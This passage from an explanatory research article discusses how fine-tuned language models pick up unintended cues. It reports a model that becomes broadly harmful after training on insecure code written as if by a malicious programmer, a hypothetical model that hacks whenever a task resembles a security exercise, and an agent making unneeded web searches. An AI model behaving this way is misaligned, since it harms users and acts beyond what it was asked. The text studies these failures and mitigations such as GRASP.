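If this carries over to realistic training, a model could learn to act on the wrong cue. The researchers describe a hypothetical developer who trains a model to hack when the prompt asks it to, but includes that request only in cybersecurity exercises. The request and the exercise then always occur together, as Spanish and code did. The model might learn to hack whenever a task looks like a security exercise, for instance because the code has an obvious weakness, even if nobody has asked it to. To find out, the developer would need security exercises without the request. Researchers have observed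 a milder example in *Spurious Tool Use*, where an agent searched the web because of a pair of answer tags. The paper's remedy is a reward that accounts for whether a tool is necessary.

### Insecure code and a malicious persona

Some surprising effects of fine-tuning may also come from a cue that the developers did not mean to teach. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the instructions used to generate the training examples, which specified vulnerabilities hidden as if by a malicious programmer. Every example therefore combined writing insecure code with a malicious persona, and the model could learn both.

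They describe a model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over the personas p that it might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, the effect will spread far beyond code. A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. When they presented the same insecure code as educational material, broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone cannot explain the misalignment.

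GRASP, the method described earlier that blocks the largest direction of weight change, gave these results on a coding model with 32 billion parameters.

| | Harmful answers, all responses | Harmful answers, incoherent responses excluded | Insecure code on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The difference between 59.1% and 4.0% suggests that much of this model's apparent misalignment came from incoherent responses. GRASP removed the apparent misalignment by both measures.

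A version that used labelled examples to find the direction did worse. Harmful answers rose from 1.0% of all its responses after one pass through the data to 9.8% after two, apparently because the model learned to encode the persona in other directions.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on human-written financial advice from Reddit, choosing posts so that 70% leaned politically right. The probability of a right-leaning response on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the financial advice, on a five-point scale, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and still fell to 0.99 with GRASP.

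These results fit the idea of a confounded persona, but they don't show that every large direction of weight change is an unwanted cue. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose tasks for which their assumptions were plausible.

### Would scaling up prediction remove the confusion?

Some alignment researchers have argued that a model trained only to predict a fixed collection of data will still be prone to confusing correlation with causation, even if it is larger and trained on more text. In their example, a person tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream on sunny days. A model that doesn't observe the weather can use shorts to predict ice cream, but it would be wrong to conclude that persuading someone to wear shorts will make them want ice cream.

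The prediction can also fail in a different climate. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days. If 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time, but if only 20% are sunny, they buy it 38% of the time. Adding data from more places changes the average but doesn't give one prediction that is right everywhere, unless the model can tell which place it is predicting for. The researchers think this matters most when developers use a predictive model to make decisions, because the model's actions create situations that were not in the training data.

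One reply is that text contains explanations of cause and effect as well as correlations, and that people also learn most of their science from books, not their own experiments. A model could also infer the weather from other details, such as sunscreen. The proponents accept that models will learn to reproduce causal explanations but doubt that they will apply them robustly. They also argue that a model can guess at a hidden cause but cannot confirm it from fixed data.

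Another reply is that a model may learn both the causal relation and the misleading correlation, so a little further training is enough to make it use the causal one. Kirichenko and colleagues' success in retraining only the last layer of image networks supports this. A more speculative version is that larger models compress their data better and will eventually discard shallow patterns, since the true causal structure explains more of the data with fewer exceptions. But in the hotel theory, the irrelevant fields keep their weight even with unlimited data, because they still improve predictions on the training distribution.

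Developers could also continue training a model after deployment. The proponents reply that if this again only teaches the model to predict what it sees, it may replace old misleading correlations with new ones. They expect more from training in which the model acts and observes the results, as in reinforcement learning. But acting helps only if it produces cases where the cues predict different labels. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* were trained by reinforcement learning and still learned to follow the answer tags.
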